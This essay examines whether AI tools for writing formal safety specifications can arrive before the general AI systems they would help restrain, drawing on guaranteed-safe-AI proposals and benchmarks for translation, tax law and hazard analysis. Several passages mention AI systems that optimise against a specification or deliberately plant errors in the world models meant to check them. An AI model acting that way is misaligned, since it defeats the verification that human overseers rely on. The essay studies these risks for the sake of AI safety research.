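5. So tools that write specifications will arrive no earlier than general models.

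The conclusion could mean any of three things, and each needs different premises.

| Reading | Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Without general AI, nobody can write the specifications at all | Premises 1 to 3, and a stronger premise 4: experts couldn't do the work however long they had |
| Speed | People with narrow tools could write them, but too slowly | Premises 1 to 4 as stated |
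| Frontier | The writer must be among the most capable models of its day | Premises 1 to 4, and one more: the breadth required grows with the capability of the system to be controlled |

Whether the tools can be ready in time depends mostly on whether the frontier reading is right. If writing specifications takes a fixed level of ability, the first model to reach that level can keep writing them for all the stronger models that follow. If the required level keeps rising, the model writing the specifications will always be about as new, and as hard to trust, as the systems people want to restrain.

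### What a proof assumes

Hardly anyone in this debate denies premise 1, but people disagree about how much it requires of the specification writer. Tegmark and Omohundro think proof is the only path to controllable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it.

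But the theorem concerns only what the axioms allow. If no proof exists, some situation consistent with the axioms breaks the property, but that situation may never occur, like a lorry stopping dead. A proven property can still fail if the axioms wrongly exclude a real event. So the theorem is reassuring only to someone who already has good axioms.

Tegmark and Omohundro mention in *Provably safe systems* that for 15 years, the code protecting US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was "00000000". If so, the rule "no launch without the correct code" could have held for all of those years even though the code was easy to guess. A specification writer who knew how people choose passwords in a hurry would have added a rule about the code, but a missile engineer might not think to apply that knowledge about people.

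*On Controllability of AI* (2020) raises a deeper doubt about premise 1. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a reasonable answer. They think there is good reason to believe that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, appears to make no difference to today's AI systems. The specification can then require the system to stay inside those domains.

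They also concede that perfect physics wouldn't be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. A specification writer needs to know a great many facts, and most of them are ordinary ones like these.

### How much does the writer have to know?

In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ben Goldhaber imagines writing a world model of biology from what he remembers of ninth-grade science. A verifier could check an AI's plans against that model, but it could guarantee very little because the model would leave so much uncertain. To do better, he would want to draw on all human knowledge so far and on experts from every relevant field.

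Ammann adds in the same interview that even a narrow domain is connected to things outside it. An AI that helps to run a power grid can have a world model of the grid alone, but people work on the grid and other systems depend on it. Her solution is to widen the model's uncertainty at its edges. The specification writer then doesn't have to model everything connected to the grid, but someone still has to know what those things are and how much trouble they could cause.

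Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more optimistic about how much people would have to supply. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, he agrees that developing accurate specifications is a major obstacle to using formal methods, and he sorts software by the burden it places on people:

- Nearly everyone wants some properties, such as a program that doesn't crash, hang or let intruders tamper with its data. He puts the human burden here at approximately nil.
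- When developers replace an existing program, its behaviour already shows roughly what users expect. The burden may be small and informal.
- For new functions, people have to explore and choose among options. AI models would ask them questions, simulate behaviour and point out unintended consequences.

He expects people to judge a proposed specification through summaries, critiques and trial runs, without having to write large amounts of formal text or even understand it. For critical systems such as aircraft controls, he also wants a formal process of deliberation.

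This looks right for software whose environment is also software. To prove that one program can't tamper with another's data, the specification writer needs a model of the processor, and chip designers already have precise ones. But Drexler's universal preferences also include the rule that flight control software should never command an aircraft to crash. That rule is easy to state, but formalising it requires a model of which commands lead to a crash, at every weight and in all weather, including with an engine out. So the writer doesn't have to choose what is acceptable, but still has to do most of the modelling.

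Drexler does take the unwritten part of premise 2 seriously, since he wants AI models to consider obvious preferences that users don't mention. The motorway standard ISO 34502 had a gap of this kind because it used "acceleration" with an unusual meaning.

However, unwritten knowledge only weakly supports the rest of the argument. If a signalling engineer has never written down some quirk of her railway, it is missing from the training data of both general and specialised models. A general model may be better at inferring the quirk or at producing useful questions for her. But the more of the relevant knowledge is unwritten, the stronger the case for keeping her involved, whichever kind of model she works with.

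### Specifications written without AI

Engineers wrote formal specifications for closed domains long before language models existed. One of the best-known is for TCAS II, a system on passenger aircraft that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. Nancy Leveson's safety group at Irvine wrote the specification as a research project, in a language that describes a system as a set of states and the conditions for moving between them. The US Federal Aviation Administration then adopted it as the official specification.

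The TCAS specification is about 400 pages long, according to the University of Washington's course notes, *TCAS specification*. Pages are a poor measure of labour, but at an invented rate of one page per working day, a single author would need more than a year and a half to write it once. Its writers reverse-engineered the requirements from pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, according to Britt's (1994) *Applying formal methods to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. Other engineers had already worked out what the system should do when two aircraft converge, so the labour of writing the 400 pages excludes much of the work of finding hazards and modelling.

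Rail interlocking, the equipment that stops a signaller from setting routes that would bring trains into conflict, is a similar case. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) describes SafeCap, a set of tools that automatically checks the data signalling engineers produce for an interlocking, without requiring them to change how they prepare it. Once somebody has formalised the signalling principles, a narrow tool can apply them without broad knowledge.

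These cases refute the necessity reading for closed domains, since people wrote the specifications and regulators or railways could use them. But they aren't evidence against premise 3, because the people who wrote these narrow specifications had general intelligence. Someone writing rules for an aircraft warning system knows without being told that a pilot may hesitate or be busy with another alarm.

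The best reason to believe premise 3 is that developers have a very good way to train models to prove things and no comparable way to train them to find hazards. Tegmark and Omohundro treat proving as a search through strings of symbols. A good proof is hard to find, but a checker of about 300 lines of Python can recognise one immediately. Splitting a proof into independent parts also shrinks the search. A proof with 40 binary choices has about 1.1 trillion candidates, whereas two independent halves of 20 choices have about 2.1 million between them.

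Drexler makes the same point about training. A proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, so a model can practise writing proofs as it would practise the board game Go, and a mistake only wastes time. No such checker exists for a model's list of the ways a car could hurt someone. If the list omits that cars can roll backward down a hill, the specification is still well-formed, and the proof based on it is still valid.

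Dalrymple and colleagues plan to use this difference. They think that an AI below the level they call ASL-4 (roughly, below human-level ability) could automate much of the proving at close to expert standard. It would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world and, they argue, have little scope to seek power there. This seems a sensible way to build a prover, but the same lack of knowledge would make the model useless for finding hazards, which requires knowing about things like roads, cells and people.

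Tegmark and Omohundro divide the labour similarly. They split the making of provably safe software into four steps: discovering the knowledge and algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want AI to do the last two, which they consider the really hard steps at present, at a speed and scale that people can't match. They note that an OpenAI model could prove 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, in 2020, and that a system from Meta could prove 82.6% two years later. They want humans to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AGI (artificial general intelligence) to make sure that nothing desirable is missing.

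So their plan also uses a general model to help with the specification, though they say little about whether that assistant would arrive in time. Their concern about timing is about a different task. A neural network might have to reach AGI level before it could convert all its own knowledge into readable code, and some researchers believe that would be too late. They propose instead that a second AI, with full access to the first one's network, extract the knowledge from outside.

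Drexler accepts premise 3 in his design. A large generalist language model would work out what people want, ask clarifying questions, and pass the work to models fine-tuned for particular tasks. The generalist has to be broad, but the design doesn't require it to be the strongest model of its day. ARIA, a British research funding agency, planned to rely on specialised models for this kind of work but later changed its plan.

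### Too few experts

Rail signalling gives some evidence for premise 4, which is a reason not to leave writing specifications to people. SYSTRA's *SafeCap*, a page from an engineering company that offers the tool, describes skilled staff as scarce relative to the number of signalling projects under way. A seller has a reason to say so, but Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, similarly attributes railways' limited use of formal methods to the need to train engineers in formal notation and specify the signalling data and principles before seeing any benefit. If this is hard for railways, which have long had well-understood rules, it will be harder in fields with no agreed rules.

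However, this work is done upfront, which also weakens the premise. A railway that has specified its signalling principles can reuse them at the next junction. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the same for AI, with each new system taking much less work to verify once the specifications and methods exist. The number of expert hours needed then depends on how many different settings there are, rather than on how many AI systems. Goldhaber wants to begin where modelling is easiest, in physical infrastructure and software, and expand from there. The supply of experts will matter more as the work moves into fields where less can be reused.

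Ammann accepts that the work has to go much faster than it has historically, and she expects AI to make that possible without replacing the experts. She wants developers to train narrow models to be highly proficient in a formal modelling language. Such a model would draft parts of a world model when an expert asked, suggest edits, and look for consequences of the current specification that would surprise the expert. She compares it to the coding assistants programmers already use. She doesn't want to automate the modelling fully, because an AI that made mistakes, or that was deliberately working against its users, could put errors into the world model meant to catch them. She wants people to be able to audit the result.

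This exposes a gap in the five-step argument. Premise 3 is about specialised models working alone, and premise 4 is about people working without much help. Both premises could be true even if experts and specialised models together are enough, with the experts supplying breadth and the models supplying speed.

To illustrate the possible speedup, suppose one specification takes a team 1,000 hours, split among the five tasks as in the first column. All the figures are invented.

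| Task | By hand | Model translates | Model also drafts hazards and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | 200 h | 200 h | 50 h |
| Modelling | 250 h | 250 h | 50 h |
| Choosing acceptable risk | 50 h | 50 h | 50 h |
| Translation | 300 h | 0 h | 0 h |
| Validation | 200 h | 200 h | 200 h |
| Total | 1,000 h | 700 h | 350 h |

A perfect translator makes the experts only about 1.4 times as productive, because they still have to do the other four tasks. The model in the last column makes them nearly three times as productive, but it has to draft a list of hazards, which a specialised model can't do well according to premise 3. Even if AI did everything except choose the acceptable risk, that choice would still take the experts 50 hours, so they could become at most 20 times as productive unless several specifications could share one decision. Whether Ammann's plan is fast enough therefore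 depends on whether the world needs three times as many specifications as experts now write or three thousand times as many, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of the number needed.

Her assistant might help with hazards by searching for surprising consequences. A narrow tool could do this well for anything the model already contains. In the car-following rule, it would quickly find the collision between a car with excellent brakes and the heavy lorry ahead of it. It couldn't find the case where a car rolls backward down a hill, because the model assumes that neither car reverses, and someone who knows about hills would have to correct that assumption first.

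Having AI do more of the writing would also reduce safety somewhat. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would bring if it worked. Hand-written specifications that cover safety comprehensively are at level 6 and take the most labour. Specifications whose parts an AI writes and people audit are at level 5. Hand-written specifications for a few limited properties, which experts can already produce, are at level 3. If experts are scarce, AI-written parts that people audit could be the best option available, though auditing takes experts too.

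### How capable would the writer have to be?

Dickson thinks even general AI wouldn't be enough. The fourth limitation he lists is that major AI help with proofs against serious AI threats will come with superintelligence, if at all. He accepts that AI is likely to help with proving, but he thinks the hardest parts come earlier, in modelling and specification. In 2024 he saw little evidence that AI would soon make a large difference there. He also thinks a safety strategy shouldn't depend on having AGI, since some threats, such as misinformation, are already here.

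His main argument is that adding AGI models would be like adding human experts. He takes AGI to mean an AI as good as a human expert at any task, which is a higher bar than general intelligence. Experts have already spent something like millions of hours on each of the relevant problems, including basic physics, biological modelling and brain scanning, and they are still far from what the proofs would need. He therefore doubts that increasing the number of experts by several factors of ten would transform the work.

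Ten thousand copies of an expert-level model, running day and night, would work about 88 million hours in a year, which is more than he says people have spent on these problems over decades. His conclusion therefore depends on something other than labour being the obstacle. That is often plausible in biology, where cells take time to grow and somebody has to run the experiments. But railway signalling is short of skilled people, so extra expert labour would help. The problems he lists also involve predicting bodies and brains in detail, which a proof based on a sound over-approximation can sometimes avoid.

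Since 2024, AI models have become very strong at writing proofs, where he expected progress, but the rest of his argument remains unsettled. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, October 2026).

The evidence on modelling is harder to interpret. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its Claude model helped discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, September 2026). The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said they had studied the system for four years and shared their findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). If their account is right, an AI contributed to biology well before superintelligence, with the help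 of knowledge that specialists had gathered.

That counts against the strong form of Dickson's claim, that major help needs superintelligence, more than it does against his caution about data. But helping to discover an enzyme system is different from writing a sound model of one, and tests of specification writing are more direct evidence.

If today's general models turn out to be good enough to write specifications, the speed reading becomes a much weaker objection to guaranteed safe AI. The specification tools would have arrived no earlier than general models, but general models are already here, and the more dangerous systems that people worry about would come later. The tools would still lag behind those systems only under the frontier reading.

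The case for the frontier reading is that a stronger system finds more ways round a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop tracking it when an AI optimises against the proxy, so a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system it restrains is good at planning. They also worry that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. If the writer of a specification has to anticipate what a cleverer system will think of, a less capable writer will eventually miss something.

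Often, though, the writer doesn't have to anticipate what a clever system will do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A beginner can write down the legal moves, and the checker will then recognise any legal move a grandmaster makes. Ammann makes a similar point in The Cognitive Revolution about move 37, a play by a Go AI that no human expert expected. A world model of the Go board covers that move like any other, because it describes what can happen on the board without predicting which moves are good. Likewise, the rule for following another car holds however clever the planning software is, provided the brakes and the road are as described.

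The frontier reading is therefore most convincing where nobody knows the rules that govern the environment. Internet servers have undiscovered bugs, and a software agent stronger than the writer of its specification may find bugs that the writer couldn't. In conversation, no list of permitted statements separates honest persuasion from manipulation. A writer weaker than the system being restrained is at a real disadvantage in these settings, unless the specification forbids the system from contacting those servers or people at all.

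Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, world models accurate enough to plan with must be possible too. This seems plausible, although a system can do great damage without accurately predicting that damage. But the argument shows only that somebody could have such a model. In the scenario it relies on, the dangerous AI already has one, and the people trying to restrain it may not.

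## How well do AI models write specifications, and do specialised models keep up?

Researchers can test the premise that specialised models lack the breadth to write specifications by giving the same requirement to a small model trained for the task and a large general one, then counting how often each produces the right formula. Most of these experiments test translation, because a computer can often check whether two formulas mean the same thing. In 2023 the small models were well ahead, but by 2026 the best general models had matched or passed them.

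### Translation

Most of the tests use linear temporal logic, which treats time as a series of steps and the world as a list of named facts, each true or false at every step. "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" becomes F(street_5) ∧ G(¬parking_lot_2). The translator has to get the formula's structure right and use the names defined in the robot's software.

In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) separated these two jobs. They replaced every name with a placeholder, so that sentences about different machines looked alike, and fine-tuned a language model of at most 770 million parameters on about 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. GPT-3 picked out the names in each new sentence, and the small model translated the result into a formula. Together they translated 95% to 97% of sentences correctly in three domains (circuits, robot navigation and office email),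 while GPT-3 alone managed 38% to 59%. GPT-4, released as the work was ending, scored 62% to 87% in a quick test on 100 sentences per domain. Both general models are now several generations old, so the comparison is out of date.

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with two of the most capable general models of late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They wanted a translator that could run aboard a robot with no network connection, so they also tested 20 small general models as released, five small models they had fine-tuned, and their own classifier, with about 400 million parameters.

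For simple instructions, the classifier answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid some place and which place that is, and a short program assembles the formula from the answers. For nested instructions, the classifier picks the parts of the formula step by step, from the outside in. Suppose that whenever a robot is at street 5, it must then avoid parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. The formula is G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)). The classifier picks G, then the arrow, then street_5 and U together, then ¬ and house_4, and finally parking_lot_2. The result is always a well-formed formula, though it may be the wrong one.

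Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, had models translate requirements into a harder target language, alternating-time temporal logic, whose formulas state what an agent or group can bring about no matter what the other agents do. Two experts wrote 1,100 requirements and their formulas by hand. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 765 of these pairs and kept 218 for testing.

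| Study | Test | Best specialised model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | Circuits | 95% | 62% (GPT-4) |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | Robot navigation | 95% | 87% (GPT-4) |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | Office email | 97% | 84% (GPT-4) |
| Aruta and colleagues (2026) | What agents can force | 84% | 86% (GPT-5.4) |
| Schön and colleagues (2026) | Robot errands, 678 instructions | 80% | 91% (Opus 5.5) |
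| Schön and colleagues (2026) | Formula shapes absent from training, 1,992 sentences | 66% | 74% (Opus 5.5) |
| Schön and colleagues (2026) | Mine rover, 599 commands | 95% | 97% (Opus 5.5) |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows don't show progress over time. In each of the last three, the general model did better than the specialised ones. The best specialised models made more than twice as many errors as Opus 5.5 on the errands, and about 1.6 times as many on the mine rover. Opus 5.5 still got roughly 17 of the 599 rover commands wrong.

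General ability matters most when a model has had no special training. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 (a Chinese open-weight model) got none of the errands right with half a billion parameters and 35% right with 7 billion, while the best of the 20 small models got 57.5%. Fine-tuning raised the half-billion version to 75%. Larger fine-tuned versions did only slightly better, scoring 80% with 1.5 billion parameters and 77% with 3 billion. Aruta and colleagues saw a similar jump for their best small model, from 46% to 84%. Fine-tuning therefore closes most of the gap between small and large models, and on some tests nearly all of it.

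Fine-tuning partly teaches a model the style of the people who wrote the dataset. When GPT-5.4 worked without examples in the Aruta test, about 69% of its correct answers differed in form from the reference formula, so an AI judge had to decide which answers meant the same as the reference. Under the judge that agreed best with human experts, the small model and GPT-5.4 scored the same. Averaged over six judges, the small model was about 5 points ahead, largely because the stricter judges rejected good formulas in which GPT-5.4 had only renamed something. Such strict marking may also explain some of the early lead of small models.

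General models helped train several of these translators. For *NL2TL*, GPT-3 wrote English sentences for randomly generated formulas and people corrected them, which took about 150 hours for 15,108 pairs. In Schön and colleagues' test with new formula shapes, a classifier trained on the 4,680 original sentences reached 44%. It reached 66% after they added 16,000 sentences from a rule-based generator and 7,488 paraphrases by Opus 5.5. They added both at once, so the test doesn't show how much Opus 5.5 contributed.

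A translator trained this way can't exist before the general model that helped train it. But Aruta and colleagues got their result from the handwritten examples and some mechanical swapping of synonyms. On that evidence, a small translator needs a pre-trained open-weight model to start from and time from two experts, but not a general model as teacher.

### What the tests supply in advance

The classifier can translate an instruction correctly only if its catalogue has a way to express it. Its accuracy is therefore the share of instructions that the catalogue covers, multiplied by its accuracy on those. For the errands, the catalogue covered 674 of 678 formulas, or 99.4%, and the classifier was right on about 80.5% of the ones it covered. Coverage was this high because the researchers wrote the catalogue after looking at the reference formulas. On the 452 instructions that had played no part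 in the design, the classifier scored 79%. For the rover, the researchers wrote both the catalogue and the commands it had to cover. People who knew the robot made the catalogue broad enough, and the small model translated the commands quickly. Ammann proposes much the same division of labour for world models.

Schön and colleagues also gave every model a list of the names it could use. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested whether models could use the right names. Each model had to express a requirement using the propositions defined in an accompanying context, and scores fell steeply. The specialised system got 27.8% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4% and GPT-4o 14.7%. Given five examples, GPT-4o wrote valid logic 78% of the time, but usually with the wrong names or with names that didn't exist. NL2TL, in a version the paper describes as relying on GPT-4, scored 6.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date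 from 2024, so the specialised system's lead is weak evidence of how it compares with the models of 2026. The drop in scores is more informative, because a real engineering project has hundreds of names and somebody has to know what each one refers to.

Even with the names settled, the reference answer can be one of several valid readings. In the formula about street 5, the operator U requires the robot to reach house 4 at some point. The English sentence could equally mean that the robot need not go to the house, but must stay out of the parking lot for good if it never does. The operator "weak until" expresses that reading. If the reference uses U, a translator that chose weak until would be marked wrong, even though the person giving the instruction might have preferred it.

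Aruta and colleagues accounted for ambiguity explicitly. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" could mean that each rover can do this alone or that the rovers can do it together, and a model had to give the formulas for both readings to get credit. However, the prompt told the models to do so, and an engineer reading a requirements document gets no such warning.

One command tells the mine rover to blast a vein and leave the blast zone within 60 seconds. The translator has to choose the right deadline from the three the system defines (30, 60 and 120 seconds) and put it in the right place. The test doesn't check whether 60 seconds is long enough for the rover to get clear, which depends on its speed and on the tunnel.

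Reported accuracy is higher in industrial control, but the task is somewhat different. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) used language models at the engineering company ABB to turn plain-language requirements for industrial plants into control logic. Over 65 test cases, the system made 98.6% of the connections correctly, and they estimated that it saved 94% to 96% of the labour. A plant would still need a specification to check the control logic against. The 98.6% is also per connection, so if a diagram had 50 connections and errors were independent (both invented assumptions), only about half of the diagrams would be free of errors.

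### Software

Program specifications are the best-measured kind because researchers can run them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) summarises a study of postconditions, which are checks that a function's output has to pass. In Lahiri's example, a request to remove duplicates from a list is ambiguous. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4 or drop the 2 altogether and return 1, 3, 4. A postcondition that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input rules out the first option.

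Language models wrote postconditions from plain-language descriptions of functions in large Java projects with hundreds of known bugs. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool for inferring postconditions had missed. GPT-4 wrote clearly better ones than GPT-3.5 or CodeLlama, a model specialised for programming. So quality rose with general ability, and specialising in code didn't make up for the difference, though CodeLlama hadn't been trained for this task. All three models are from 2022 and 2023, so the comparison is dated.

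The study supplied much of the hard part, since each function already existed and came with a description of its purpose. Anyone writing a specification for a whole application starts with less. *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 blog post on AI-written code, argues that the specification for a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the program.

### Traffic rules and tax law

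Laws are already written down, but they usually leave more room for interpretation than a command to a robot. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how researchers have formalised by hand parts of the German traffic code and of the Vienna Convention, a treaty on road traffic. One of its examples is "if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection". A careless translator might write G(red → F stopped), which a car could satisfy by running the light and stopping an hour later. *TR2MTL* (2024), an early attempt to translate traffic rules with a language model, prompted the model to reason step by step because the rules were too complex for the methods that had worked on robot commands.

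Tax law has drawn more attention. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) attributes this to tax rules being mostly calculations, with fewer open-textured terms (words such as "reasonable" that take judgement to apply).

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, gave models nine sections of the US federal tax code and 100 invented taxpayers. For each taxpayer, the model had to write the relevant rules and the facts of the case as a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answer. A program counted as correct if it gave the tax owed to the nearest dollar. The last column shows how often the same model got the tax right without writing a program.

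| Model | Program correct | Program wrong | Program gave no answer | Correct without a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 1 | 43 | 56 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 | 43 | 46 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38 | 10 | 52 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39 | 31 | 30 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 13 | 34 | 76 |
| o3 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 56 |

The general models varied far more than the fine-tuned translators, writing between one and 75 correct programs. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 did worse than the older o3, mainly because a third of its programs failed to run. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 also calculated many more taxes correctly when they answered directly than when they wrote Prolog programs, so a model can evidently apply a rule without being able to formalise it.

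Wrong answers are much more harmful than failures to run, because someone who didn't already know the answer would see no sign of the error in the program. One in six of o3's working programs gave the wrong tax. The nine sections were also easier than real law, because the people who built the dataset had edited them to be self-contained and unambiguous. Each program had to be right only about the rules involved in one taxpayer's case.

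Jurayj and colleagues tried to help weaker models without fine-tuning them. They supplied handwritten Prolog versions of the statutes and five similar cases already translated, so the model only had to formalise the facts of the new case. Results improved greatly, and ordinary chat models beat the reasoning models that had previously outperformed them. This supports the hope that experts can write the shared rules once and leave the repetitive translation to weaker models, although experts still did the hardest part.

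*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports a similar division of work for the US tax code. A language model helped turn provisions into Prolog rules, but reliably finding contradictions between them required a conventional logic program.

Some reported success rates don't measure whether the output is correct. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger had GPT-4.1 translate French tax law into Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, and it produced valid code 88.8% of the time. "Valid" here means only that the code obeys Catala's grammar. The share of correct output can be much lower. On the test with fixed names, 78% of GPT-4o's formulas were valid but only 15% were correct.

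A program that misreads the law can also get full marks if the answer key rests on the same misreading. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a paper on the legal status of small firms in Korea, reviews earlier attempts to turn law into code. Researchers had graded these against the tax office's own program, a calculator, the researchers' own encodings or a single official outcome. None had checked the rules against independent records of what happened to real people or firms as the law changed.

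For law with many open-textured terms, researchers have done the modelling themselves. *Machina Pauliana* deals with a Dutch rule that lets a bankruptcy trustee undo deals that harmed creditors. A case can depend on whether the debtor should have known that the deal would harm creditors, which calculation can't settle. The researchers wrote the formal rules by hand in Catala, and the language model only fills in the inputs for each case, drawing on earlier judgments.

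### Hazards

Breadth should matter most for finding hazards, but far fewer experiments have studied this task than translation. Several of them use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers and looks for commands that could cause harm even when every part works as designed. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, found that language models could complete steps of such an analysis with high accuracy when tested on real analyses by engineers and researchers.

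Completing an analysis that engineers have begun is easier than starting one, because the engineers have already decided what the system is and which losses matter. A finished analysis is also a limited answer key, since a model gets credit only for the hazards that the engineers found. For example, no key would have included the car that rolls backward down a hill before somebody at Mobileye thought of it.

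*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the work on a larger scale. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard under which engineers rate each dangerous situation for severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the people involved could avoid harm). A table in the standard converts the ratings into a class from A to D, with D the strictest. Situations below A are labelled QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. Small errors of judgement can change the class a good deal. For example, a moderately common situation that could cause a fatal accident is class C if drivers could hardly prevent the harm and class A if nearly all of them could.

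The dataset has 3,000 cases from real automotive projects, with analyses by certified safety engineers. Every case concerns the same fault, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Nine general models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the fault and a description of the manoeuvre, the road, the weather, the speeds and who else was there. They also saw three similar cases with the engineers' answers.

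The models almost always identified who was in danger, scoring up to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did much worse at explaining how the fault would lead to harm in that particular situation, where the best score was 0.2. With scores this low, many of the models' hazard descriptions must have missed what made the situation dangerous, though Wu and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are plausible. Their own error analysis also found that the most common failure in these explanations was leaving out critical details of the situation.

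The models also did badly at assigning the risk class. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1 and chose the right class 41.5% of the time. For comparison, two engineers who independently reviewed the finished analyses agreed on about 90% of the entries. Reviewing an answer is easier than producing one, so that figure probably overstates how well engineers would do the models' task, but the gap is large.

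When a case belonged in class A, B or C, the models labelled it QM, which requires no special safety measures, 14.9% of the time. The rate rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues had them write out their reasoning first. An engineer who relied on those labels would not write the specifications those cases needed, so a verifier would have nothing to check.

More capable models did not do reliably better. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.260 and 0.259, about the same as GPT-5.5, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.208. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra weren't tested. All nine were general models, so the test doesn't show whether a small model fine-tuned on the 1,600 training cases would beat them. The translation results suggest that it might, because much of the task is learning how engineers apply one standard to one kind of fault. Even a model that did would be far from finding hazards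 unaided, since Wu and colleagues told every model what had gone wrong with the car.

Premise 3 is that specialised models can't find hazards because they lack breadth, which implies that general models can. In the best available test, general models had the breadth but still couldn't match the engineers. If that is also true of the newest models, they need more than breadth, and specifications of this kind will depend on experts for longer than the five-step argument assumes.

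An AI model that carries out the analysis also adds hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes building such a tool and then applying STPA to it. This revealed hazards that engineers wouldn't meet in an ordinary analysis, such as a tampered system description that skews the results or a report released with unresolved errors. The paper's remedies include 21 principles for the analysis and 8 for the software and people around it, each tied to a check in the code.

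Choosing acceptable risk is the only one of the five tasks that no experiment measures. Researchers study modelling and validation in other ways. The automotive test comes closest, because the models had to judge how severe and how controllable an accident would be. But ISO 26262 already specifies how strict to be for each combination, just as legislators had set the tax rates and the mine's engineers had set the three deadlines. It would be hard to grade a model on such a decision, because the only answer key would be someone else's opinion. In the mine, for example, the rover's speed determines the shortest deadline that could work, but the operator has to decide how much margin the rover is worth.

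## Can AI systems build the world models?

The translation tests supplied the names and their meanings, but somebody modeling a power grid has to choose which quantities matter and describe how each one responds to what the operators do. A language model can attempt this by writing the world model as a program, or a neural network can learn from data how its surroundings change. Either way, somebody still has to show that the model is right, and some researchers hope to do that with physics written in a form a computer can check.

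### A program that a language model writes

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built a system that learns the rules of a small world by writing them in Python. The world is a set of objects, each with a name, a position and a few properties, such as whether a door is locked. The system works in a loop:

1. The agent takes at least ten random actions. For each one it records the state before, the action, the state after and any reward.
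2. GPT-4 reads a random sample of these records and writes two functions. One computes the next state from the present state and an action, and the other computes the reward.
3. The program runs on all the records. Wherever its output is wrong, GPT-4 receives the failed cases together with its code and revises it.
4. A planner, which is an ordinary search algorithm, looks for a series of actions that would earn a reward if the program were right. If none exists, GPT-4 has to revise the program until one does.
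5. The agent carries out the plan, apart from an occasional random move. If something happens that the program didn't predict, the loop returns to step 3.

Step 4 pushes the agent to try things. In one test, it had to pick up a box behind a locked door. Its first program covered only turning left and right, so GPT-4 added a guess about moving forward, and the next plan had the agent walk straight through the locked door. Later plans wrongly had the agent step onto the key to pick it up, and then lift the box while still holding the key. Each failure led to a corrected rule, and the program was right within 100 actions. A standard reinforcement-learning method, which learns by trial and error without writing down any rules, had not learned the task after 300 million actions.

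Tang and colleagues also prove that the agent reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions. Here D is the largest number of moves needed to get from any state to any other, and K is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the rest. The limit holds because each plan either works or fails within D moves, and the agent can learn something new from a failure at most K times. With D = 30 and K = 9 (invented figures), the limit is 300 actions.

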